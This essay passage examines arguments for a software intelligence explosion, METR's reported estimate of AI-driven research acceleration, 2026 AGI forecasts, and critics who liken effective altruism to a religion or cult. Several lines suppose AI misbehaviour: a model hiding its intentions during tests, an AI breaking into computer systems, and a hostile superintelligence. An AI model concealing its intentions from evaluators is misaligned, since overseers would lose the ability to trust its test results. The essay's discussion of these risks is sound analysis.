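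He also answers people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. The argument works for any ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that one, so an explosion in programming ability might bring an explosion in scientific ability but do little for wisdom. This makes the third premise easier to test, because researchers can ask how much a better AI programmer speeds up work on the next one.

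### A model of the feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply to AI a method economists already used to describe research that gets harder as it goes on. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group that MacAskill helped to found. They hold the number of chips fixed and ask what better software could do alone. When software quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work, for example by running twice as many AI researchers.

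Their key number is r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research, the loop works like this:

- With r = 2, total research has to grow 1.41 times (the square root of 2) for software to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as productive, so it finishes in 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long.
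- With r = 0.5, total research has to quadruple for software to double once. Each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and twice the productivity only halves the wait, so it takes twice as long.

The general rule is

length of next doubling ÷ length of this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

which is less than 1 whenever r is above 1. Progress then keeps speeding up, and if r is below 1 it keeps slowing down, even though AI does all the work and never stops improving. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings, which make the software 32 times better, take this long:

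| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | 98 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.3 years |

A value of r just above 1 makes less difference than the word "explosion" suggests. With r = 1.2, the fifth doubling still takes seven and a half months. At r = 2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within three and a half years, which is impossible. So r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the chips can run. A real explosion would therefore be temporary, and its size would depend on how far today's software is from that limit.

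Eth and Davidson concluded that r could well be above 1. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. It estimated that if AI can do all the research, there is about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

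That range covers the whole table, from a century in the top row to little more than two years in the bottom row. The data behind it are thin. Both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Those cover a handful of fields and put r a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and somewhat above 1 for computer vision. Nobody keeps good records of how much research went into any of these programs, so the estimates often rest on stand-ins such as the number of people publishing. Forethought then had to use judgement to adjust the results for research done entirely by AI, which nobody had yet seen. The estimates make an explosion plausible, but they don't justify confidence either way.

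### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad (2024) thinks even this gives the idea too much credit. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence, that its defenders assume the growth it depends on, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the ordinary reasons for doubt.

One of those reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's example is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That doesn't rule out an explosion. Over the same period, the number of transistors rose roughly a millionfold, or 20 doublings, while research rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced nearly five doublings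 of transistors, so r was close to 5. That is much higher than an explosion would require, but none occurred because the chips weren't doing the research.

Thorstad replies that transistors are the wrong thing to count. In chess and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence is more like strength at chess than like the number of transistors, enormous increases in computing power may produce only modest increases in intelligence. Chalmers had also seen this problem, and conceded that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Forethought's model partly avoids the problem by counting research labour instead of intelligence. The number of AI researchers doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured, but many mediocre researchers may never have an idea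 that one brilliant researcher would.

Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. AI may well take over the last tenth too. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips, which are made in factories and take longer to produce than software.

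A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of how much this matters. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets it out, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. If researchers had measured r in years when laboratories were adding both people and chips, a feedback loop that runs on labour alone would need an r above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2 already includes a judgement about this, but the example shows that a reasonable change in assumptions can easily change whether r is above the threshold.

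Thorstad's remaining objection is that physics limits growth. This counts against an infinite explosion but does little to rule out a finite one. Chalmers's argument requires only enough steps to get from AI+ to AI++. Chips and electricity will run short at some point, but nobody knows whether AI will by then be just above human ability or far beyond it.

### Evidence from inside a laboratory

Thorstad published in May 2024, when AI did little of AI research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Within ten days in November 2026, AI systems also helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for 167 years. Proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory came in the same ten days. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes these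 results and adds that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

The proofs are very strong evidence that AI can match or beat the best experts at some of the hardest thinking people do, but they are weaker evidence of a feedback loop. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas testing an idea for a better AI model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

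The best evidence on AI improving itself comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff from METR, an organisation that independently tests AI systems, worked there from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index that combines many test scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

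Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate from the remaining evidence runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests also have clear answers, while a lot of real work doesn't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the speed-up entirely believable, but grants that the public models alone could also be explained by one model making a sudden jump while the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased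 models rule that explanation out.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent figure. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that once this is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had already ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that is separate from the computing power used for experiments. AI may still be the reason for buying the chips, but the distinction matters for a runaway loop, because software can be copied in minutes and a data centre takes much longer to build.

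Other measures support the same conclusion as METR's but have their own problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that researchers got more than twice as much done, provided that each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Staff themselves report a speed-up of around 12 times, but in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

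Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a speed-up of 10 or 12 times in research labour could fit with AI progress that has only doubled. Progress comes from both better software and more training chips, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Better software in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required gain in labour to perhaps ten times. Cotra thinks this speed-up could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her earlier forecast, which Scott Alexander used in 2022, gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052.

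Thorstad could use the same arithmetic. If researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress, harder ideas and slow experiments are absorbing most of the gain, just as he predicted. The question is whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty does. A year at double speed can't settle that, because it fits both a new steady pace and the start of a loop that keeps accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although the analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted. If the pace in late 2027 is four times the old one, sceptics will have few arguments left. If it is still only double, the case for a runaway loop will be much weaker.

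### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had been revising its dates all year. In April, its founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term refers to the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

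In November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

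Their reasoning depends less on a runaway feedback loop than the dates might suggest. One method extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends the growth in staff's own estimates of how much faster they work, and gives mid-2028. Only some of the methods include the feedback loop. So a person can doubt that r is above 1 and still find the forecast for AI researchers reasonable.

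The methods are less independent than they look, though, because most of them rely on data from one company and METR's analysis of it. Lifland and colleagues call METR's findings their biggest single source, and they published quickly, warning of possible errors in the modelling. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration they now think has happened had less than a 4 per cent chance even in the version of their model with the shortest timelines. Such a surprise should make forecasters less sure of the model's next estimate, which could be too early or too late.

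Leaders of Google DeepMind, a competitor to Anthropic, give similar dates. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. His co-founder Shane Legg has long given roughly even odds of a "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, by 2028.

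Heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, but effective altruists are no longer the only people who believe in short timelines. Legg and Hassabis's forecasts concern Chalmers's first premise, not superintelligence. Someone who accepts both forecasts still has to decide how likely the third premise is.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades, and that people will remain in control of it.

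Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people tend to merge when they discuss a singularity: inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factory owners got little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them and retrained their workers. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has to deal with law, liability and staff who are used to working differently, and a more capable model removes few of these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how useful a model is, because tests leave out most of what makes a job hard.

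This is a good reason to doubt that the world will change all at once, even if AI research speeds up. Nothing METR measured at Anthropic is evidence of how soon a ministry or a building firm will change how it works. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, who don't respond faster just because an AI designed the drug.

Slow adoption is a weaker reason to doubt the feedback loop, because the organisations that would have to adopt automated researchers are the AI laboratories. They build the tools themselves, face few rules about using them and are competing to be first. They have adopted AI for coding far faster than factories adopted electric motors. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't limit every danger. A company could train a superintelligence while most offices were still learning to use older models, and an AI could break into computer systems whose owners had never adopted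 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI's power depends on what people let it do, so a highly capable AI need not control anything. They favour building resilience, meaning defences and institutions that can absorb many kinds of failure, including people misusing AI. That advice makes sense if r is below 1, because institutions would then have time to notice and correct mistakes. If r is well above 1, a laboratory could go from the first superhuman AI researcher to a far more capable system within a couple of years, and any safety work not finished by then might come too late.

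## The comparison with religion

Scholars have made a strong case that the story of the singularity resembles a religious one, with an approaching end, a being of enormous power and the hope of eternal life. But a story can have these features without anyone taking it on faith. Whether effective altruists take this one on faith depends mostly on what they do when the evidence changes. Some critics go further and call the movement a cult, which is a claim more about how members treat each other than about what they believe.

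### The apocalyptic pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, drew the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), before effective altruism had a name. He compared early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular science books about robots and AI. In both he found people who felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. In the books about AI, the trouble with this world is the human body, which ages and limits the mind. Heaven is a virtual world that people enter by copying their minds into machines, and they need never die because a copy can be copied again.

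The pattern fits Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec closely, and Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream among their successors. It fits less well with a researcher who expects superintelligence, dreads it and wants governments to delay it, because that researcher fears the end of the world but has little hope of a heaven.

Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, directs the criticism at Silicon Valley's billionaires in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) reports that Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible, and whether anyone should want them. Horgan, a science journalist who was the token sceptic at a Singularity Summit in 2008, adds that effective altruism gives rich men cover for their ambitions. His best example is a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying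 that climate change won't be particularly difficult to deal with once there is a really powerful superintelligence. A promise of rescue can make people careless about present harm, but Altman isn't an effective altruist, and people who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone have little reason to be complacent while they wait for it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which The Economist first published in 2023, describes a schism between two sects that both descend from Vinge's 1993 essay. One is terrified of godlike machines and the other worships progress. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who belongs to the second sect, uses the words "we believe" 113 times and lists patron saints. The text that most resembles a creed therefore comes from an opponent of the AI safety movement. Farrell's main complaint,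 which would stand even if one of the sects turned out to be right, is that their concerns take attention away from other questions. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, extinction and AI's promise filled the main programme, while other topics went to a side event called the AI Fringe.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi described two rival churches in a 2016 essay for Aeon. His "singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a duty to prevent this or make it harmless. His "AItheists" are certain that true machine intelligence can never exist. Floridi thought both groups distracted people from the harm ordinary software does. He also called true AI logically possible but utterly implausible, a judgement that is much harder to defend now. Two of the three singularitarian beliefs are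 forecasts that evidence can support or undermine, and heads of AI laboratories now hold them too.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres make a broader historical claim about seven movements, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives and greater abilities. Extropians and cosmists, whose views are nearly the same, want to settle space and create minds very different from human ones.

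Gebru and Torres compare the TESCREAL bundle with Christianity because both offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse. Their 2024 First Monday paper, which Gebru's research institute DAIR introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics. Early in the twentieth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. Later ones hoped to improve people through genetic engineering and other technology, and transhumanism grew out of this second wave.

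The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society, and the theologian Oliver Dürr traces transhumanism's descent from eugenics in *Transhumanism*. But eugenicist origins alone don't discredit an idea. Ronald Fisher, who introduced randomisation into the design of experiments, was also a eugenicist. GiveWell relies on randomised trials to choose malaria charities, and Fisher's eugenics doesn't count against those trials or the bednets they support. The ancestry matters if people today still hold the objectionable ideas, so critics need to find those ideas in current work.

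*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that people in AI safety don't treat racism against Black people as catastrophic enough to address, and that this is no surprise in a field with deep ties to eugenics. The neglect may be real, but it has a simpler explanation. Anyone who sets out to prevent human extinction, including people who track asteroids, will give a low priority to harms that don't threaten extinction, whatever they think about race.

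Better evidence comes from the definition of existential risk. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba points out that Bostrom's 2002 essay on the subject counted failure to reach technological maturity, or to spread beyond Earth, as an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. The term looks neutral and technical but contains a vision of salvation, which a reader could easily adopt without noticing. A person can still reject Bostrom's idea of a good future and want to avoid extinction, because the argument from present lives doesn't depend on that idea.

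The word "bundle" is also a problem. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the seven as "distinct but overlapping communities", which few people would dispute. But Torres often claims more, and the writer and animal welfare researcher Ozy Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing them all. Effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

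Brennan does think that the label is useful for identifying shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. They can only have this argument because they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. In the same way, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice first that both believed in elections. Torres makes much the same point about the common origins of AI's boosters and doomers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The label is still a poor guide to what any one person believes.

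According to Brennan, the real disagreement is over facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect it worry about climate change. That is mostly right about short timelines, although the value people place on future lives also affects how much money they think a small risk deserves. Brennan then attacks Torres's wish to slow or halt technological innovation, which is a fair subject for debate but doesn't help settle whether Torres has described effective altruists correctly. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to Yudkowsky's position.

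### What "religious" can mean

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who studies AI and new religious movements, separates explicit from implicit religion. In Sea of Faith Network's *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, explicit religiosity means building a belief system around a coming superintelligence. The engineer Anthony Levandowski did this when he founded a church called Way of the Future. He argued that if an AI does everything a god can do, it is a god for all practical purposes. The looser category, implicit religiosity, covers secular people whose ideas about AI follow religious patterns, whether or not they notice.

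Religious language alone is poor evidence of either. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that used the title phrase. The most popular was by a Twitter executive who had heard it from a Lyft driver having a good day. Some users were joking, some were speaking figuratively, and others seemed to be making a claim about how the world works, and readers could easily mistake one for another. When Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI research risked "summoning the demon", he was presumably speaking figuratively. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Singler places such remarks on a spectrum from metaphorical to metaphysical, and says that an observer can't prove where a remark falls on it.

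Singler treats faith in superintelligence as part of a long history of people making gods. She doesn't use "religious" as an insult, and she takes no position on whether any god exists. She doesn't accept that AI simply fills a gap that God left, and warns that this explanation treats religion as a response to need and ignores culture, desire and beauty. Her warning weakens Torres's theory that atheists who lacked meaning and hope invented a secular religion to replace the old one. Brennan answers that theory by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it.

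Scholars of religion disagree about how much the resemblance counts against the belief. Randall Reed, whom Singler discusses, accepts that people imagine superintelligence as a god, but adds that a real one might have godlike power and be dangerous. Singler answers that Reed underestimates how much such scenarios come from a culture where people already think in apocalyptic terms. Both could be right, because an idea that resembles religion can still be true. In the 1930s Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, argued that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". He was roughly correct, though the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis.

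The origin of a belief does affect how much weight its popularity deserves. If people raised on stories of the apocalypse find another such story easy to believe, its popularity at an effective altruism conference is poor evidence that it is true. Measurements of the pace of AI research don't have this problem, because a person's upbringing doesn't change how many tests a model passes.

### The end, the afterlife and the machine god

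Fewer effective altruists expect AI to end the world than the comparison suggests. Olvera describes those who put the chance above 50 per cent as a loud minority, and on Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, catastrophe probably won't happen. Secular movements also warn of the end of the world. Atomic scientists have kept a Doomsday Clock since 1947, and one group of climate activists is called Extinction Rebellion. These movements can point to existing bombs and measurable warming, while people who fear superintelligence depend more on argument because it doesn't exist yet.

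Many transhumanists hope for immortality, and the rationalist community includes plenty of transhumanists. But that hope plays no part in the case for bednets, and the case for AI safety doesn't depend on it either. In many religions, salvation depends on belief or conduct, whereas effective altruists would gain nothing from a safe superintelligence that outsiders wouldn't, except perhaps the feeling of having helped. If it cured cancer, it would cure it for sceptics too, and a hostile superintelligence would kill even the people who had donated to stop it.

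One well-known idea does connect conduct with punishment. In 2010 a LessWrong user suggested that a future superintelligence might torture people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Others named this idea Roko's basilisk. Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats it as implicit religion that draws on older religious arguments, and reports that it caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. Yudkowsky deleted the post. Although a few readers were truly afraid, the basilisk would reward people for building superintelligence as fast as possible, which is roughly the opposite of what AI safety donors fund. The idea has lasted longer as a joke, and Farrell notes that Musk met the musician Grimes through a joke about it.

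The comparison with religion is strongest when superintelligence is imagined as a godlike agent. Reed lists three traditional attributes of God that people readily give it: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Goodness is not on the list, and Bostrom argues that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so its intelligence is no reason to trust it. People who accept this argument respond by testing earlier systems, looking for ways to switch a superintelligence off and asking governments to inspect the companies that build it, much as they might with a nuclear reactor, rather than by praying to it or seeking its favour. Singler calls the God in this comparison a very reduced one, and a believer who thinks of God mainly as loving or just would hardly recognise it.

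### Parables, tithes and prophets

The customs that look most religious come from the movement's work on poverty. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes Singer's essay on famine as "brief and repetitive, like biblical poetry", and calls its drowning child example a parable that is a turning point for many young effective altruists. Levov first heard the parable from Zachary Robinson. He and his friends attacked the idea, and he tried to forget it, but it kept bothering him.

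That describes conversion well, but it also describes how people become vegetarians or join a campaign against landmines, and it doesn't involve AI. The nearest thing to a tithe is the Giving What We Can pledge, in which people promise to give at least a tenth of their income until they retire. Many effective altruists have never signed it. Trade unions collect dues too, but seldom as much as a tenth of income, so in this respect effective altruism is more like a church than like most secular movements. But critics are wrong to cite the pledge as evidence of a religion of the singularity, because it began as a promise to help very poor people, at a time when AI was a minor interest.

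Prophets and sacred texts are easier to find on the AI side. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), by the software engineer Ian Duncan, has chapters called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Yudkowsky set out his ideas in the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think, and in a Harry Potter story of 660,000 words. Many rationalists have read at least some of this, but effective altruists who came to the movement through Singer or GiveWell may have read none of it. Marxists and environmentalists also have founding books, and the more useful question is whether followers can say that the founder is wrong. Karnofsky said this of Yudkowsky in 2012, and his organisation later became the main funder of the field. MacAskill has also criticised Yudkowsky's latest book.

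The habit of publishing mistakes, as GiveWell does on a page of its website, mildly resembles confession. Hospitals also hold meetings to discuss their mistakes. The wider movement doesn't require members to disclose their private thoughts to a superior, although one group at its edge came close to doing so.

Torres is the best-known case of heresy. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres describes about a decade of research promoting longtermism, followed by a public break in 2019. Torres has since received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns these but replies that no respected thinker in the movement supports them, and that people online send death threats over films. Effective altruism has no authority that can forbid a belief, but its large funders can decline to pay for a critic's work, which is a milder penalty that may discourage more people.

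### Whether the beliefs change

William Miller, a farmer and preacher in New York State, calculated that Christ would return by March 1844. When Christ did not return by then, his followers settled on 22 October of that year. After that day passed too, some of them decided that the date was right but that they had misunderstood the event, which they believed had taken place in heaven.

People who predict thinking machines also have a poor record. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, notes that scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers have been calling human-level AI imminent since the middle of the twentieth century. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. This long run of missed dates is a reason to doubt new predictions, though a weaker one once AI systems have started to prove famous theorems.

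The recent forecasts have changed differently from Miller's. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back after publishing *AI 2027* and brought them forward again in 2026, each time before any date had passed and with reasons that outsiders could criticise. Kurzweil is a harder case because he has kept to 2045 for two decades, and Horgan reports that at 77 he still expects science to conquer death. Keeping the same date for so long looks like faith, but Kurzweil would also have had no reason to change it if he had been right from the start.

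However, a person can move a forecast by two years without reconsidering whether superintelligence is dangerous or whether donors can do anything about it. Critics reasonably worry that no test result would count against the belief that AI is dangerous. Researchers may take an AI model's bad behavior in a test as a sign of danger, but if the model behaves well, they may suspect that it is hiding its intentions.

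Yudkowsky himself stated the rule that forbids this, in a 2007 essay on what he called the conservation of expected evidence. It follows from ordinary probability theory:

P(danger) = P(good result) × P(danger if good) + P(bad result) × P(danger if bad)

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks the next model is equally likely to behave well or badly. If bad behaviour would raise her estimate to 15 per cent, good behaviour has to lower it to 5 per cent, because the two possible estimates must average out to her current 10. If she thinks good behaviour is nine times as likely as bad, it needs to lower her estimate only to about 9.4 per cent. A small response to good news can therefore be reasonable, but by the rationalists' own standard, anyone who would be alarmed by bad news is making a mistake if good news doesn't lower their estimate at all.

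Critics can therefore fairly ask any individual what would lower their estimate, and by how much. Some effective altruists could answer well and others probably couldn't. Karnofsky's move from critic to funder shows that people in the movement change their minds about AI, but he moved towards the belief, as religious converts do. Torres moved away from it and left. If people who lose the belief tend to leave, those who remain will look more certain than the arguments alone would have made them.

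Sceptics should face the same question. Someone who was sure in 2016 that machines would never do original mathematics, and is equally sure now that they will never do AI research unaided, also seems to hold a belief that doesn't respond to evidence.

Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, defended the whole movement in the title of a 2014 essay, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. The question is how to do the most good, and members don't have to accept any particular answer. This fits the many members who work on malaria or farm animals and pay little attention to AI. It is less convincing as a description of the movement's social life, because members can still expect a certain answer, and a newcomer who reached a different one would learn more about the movement from their reactions than from Toner's title.

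### The cult charge

A cult, in the usual sense, controls its members, which a religion need not do. Its leaders isolate people from outsiders, demand obedience and make it hard to leave. Torres published a long essay in December 2025 arguing that effective altruism is a dangerous cult, and returned to the theme in September 2026.

Much of the 2026 essay is about hypocrisy. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and fly in private jets. The main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who took MacAskill's advice to earn money to give away, and is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Another is a manor house near Oxford, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation bought for $18.5 million and most members didn't know about until Torres tweeted about it. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* puts the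 price at £15 million and calculates that the money could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention.

That purchase is hard to defend by the movement's own calculations. But universities and development charities also buy grand buildings and court donors who turn out to be crooks. The examples from effective altruism show poor judgement and some secrecy, but not leaders controlling members' lives. The secrecy is more relevant, because people can't hold leaders to account for decisions they don't know about.

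The evidence of control is much stronger for a few groups at the edge of the rationalist community. Brennan interviewed ten people with links to such groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and clients, so Brennan had unusual access but less distance than a stranger would. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups did no serious harm.

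Other groups did a great deal of harm. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, are linked to six violent deaths. Brennan attributes their violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, gave one man great power over its members. When somebody objected to his conduct, he asked several followers for their opinion and sent only the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

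No single person was to blame for what went wrong at Leverage Research. Its staff developed a theory of the mind and tried it on one another in hours-long sessions, where they said what they "really" believed about their partners or colleagues. They lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for food, housing and therapy. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for harmful thoughts that pass between people, and many came to take it more or less literally. Eventually, factions used occult rituals against each other.

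Belief in superintelligence contributed to some of this. The Sequences seem to promise that readers can learn to think better and join the few who will decide humanity's future. Many people then find they lack the skills to work on AI, and if they also believe extinction is near, they may attach themselves to any group that offers a role. One interviewee said that the argument from dead babies "justifies an awful lot". Another, who knew the Zizians, said that such high stakes made small matters seem enormous, so that a quarrel over the washing-up felt about as serious as a gunfight with the police.

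The same belief helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on him learning to program. He learned, found a job and now gives to both AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common path. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from these communities and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

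Half a dozen groups don't make the whole rationalist community a cult, let alone the effective altruists who overlap with it. Brennan finds the wider community "remarkably functional", and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting when they are. Nobody has compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in churches, start-ups or political groups of the same size. Without that comparison, neither critics nor defenders can show whether rationalism produces unusually many such groups.

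Brennan found that groups did better when something outside them could show that they were failing. At Leverage, the team that worked on launching a cryptocurrency was among the healthier ones, while the teams that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's minds were the worst. People who work on AI safety can go for years without that kind of outside correction, unless they choose work that strangers can test, such as software or papers that a reviewer may reject.

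## Where the money goes

eNCA reported Zachary Robinson's claim that global health and development "gets much more money than AI". He was referring to the whole effective altruism movement. Two weeks later, in November, Jacob Davis examined the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). By his count, nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health. Both can be right, because Davis counted only one funder.

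### One funder and the whole movement

The best estimate for the whole movement comes from Giving What We Can, which surveys the 70 or so organisations that raise or direct money on effective altruist principles. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that these organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025. About 50 per cent (roughly $1 billion) went to global health and 30 per cent (roughly $600 million) to reducing catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Animal welfare received 10 per cent and climate change 5 per cent.

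Coefficient moved half of the $2 billion, directing about 50 per cent of its share to catastrophic risks and 35 per cent to global health. GiveWell moved another $490 million, all to global health, which put health well ahead overall.

Moore's percentages are rough, and some funders didn't send in their figures, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Moore thinks probably moves more than $10 million a year. Unreported gifts to AI would have to total about $400 million to close the gap, so the ranking is probably right.

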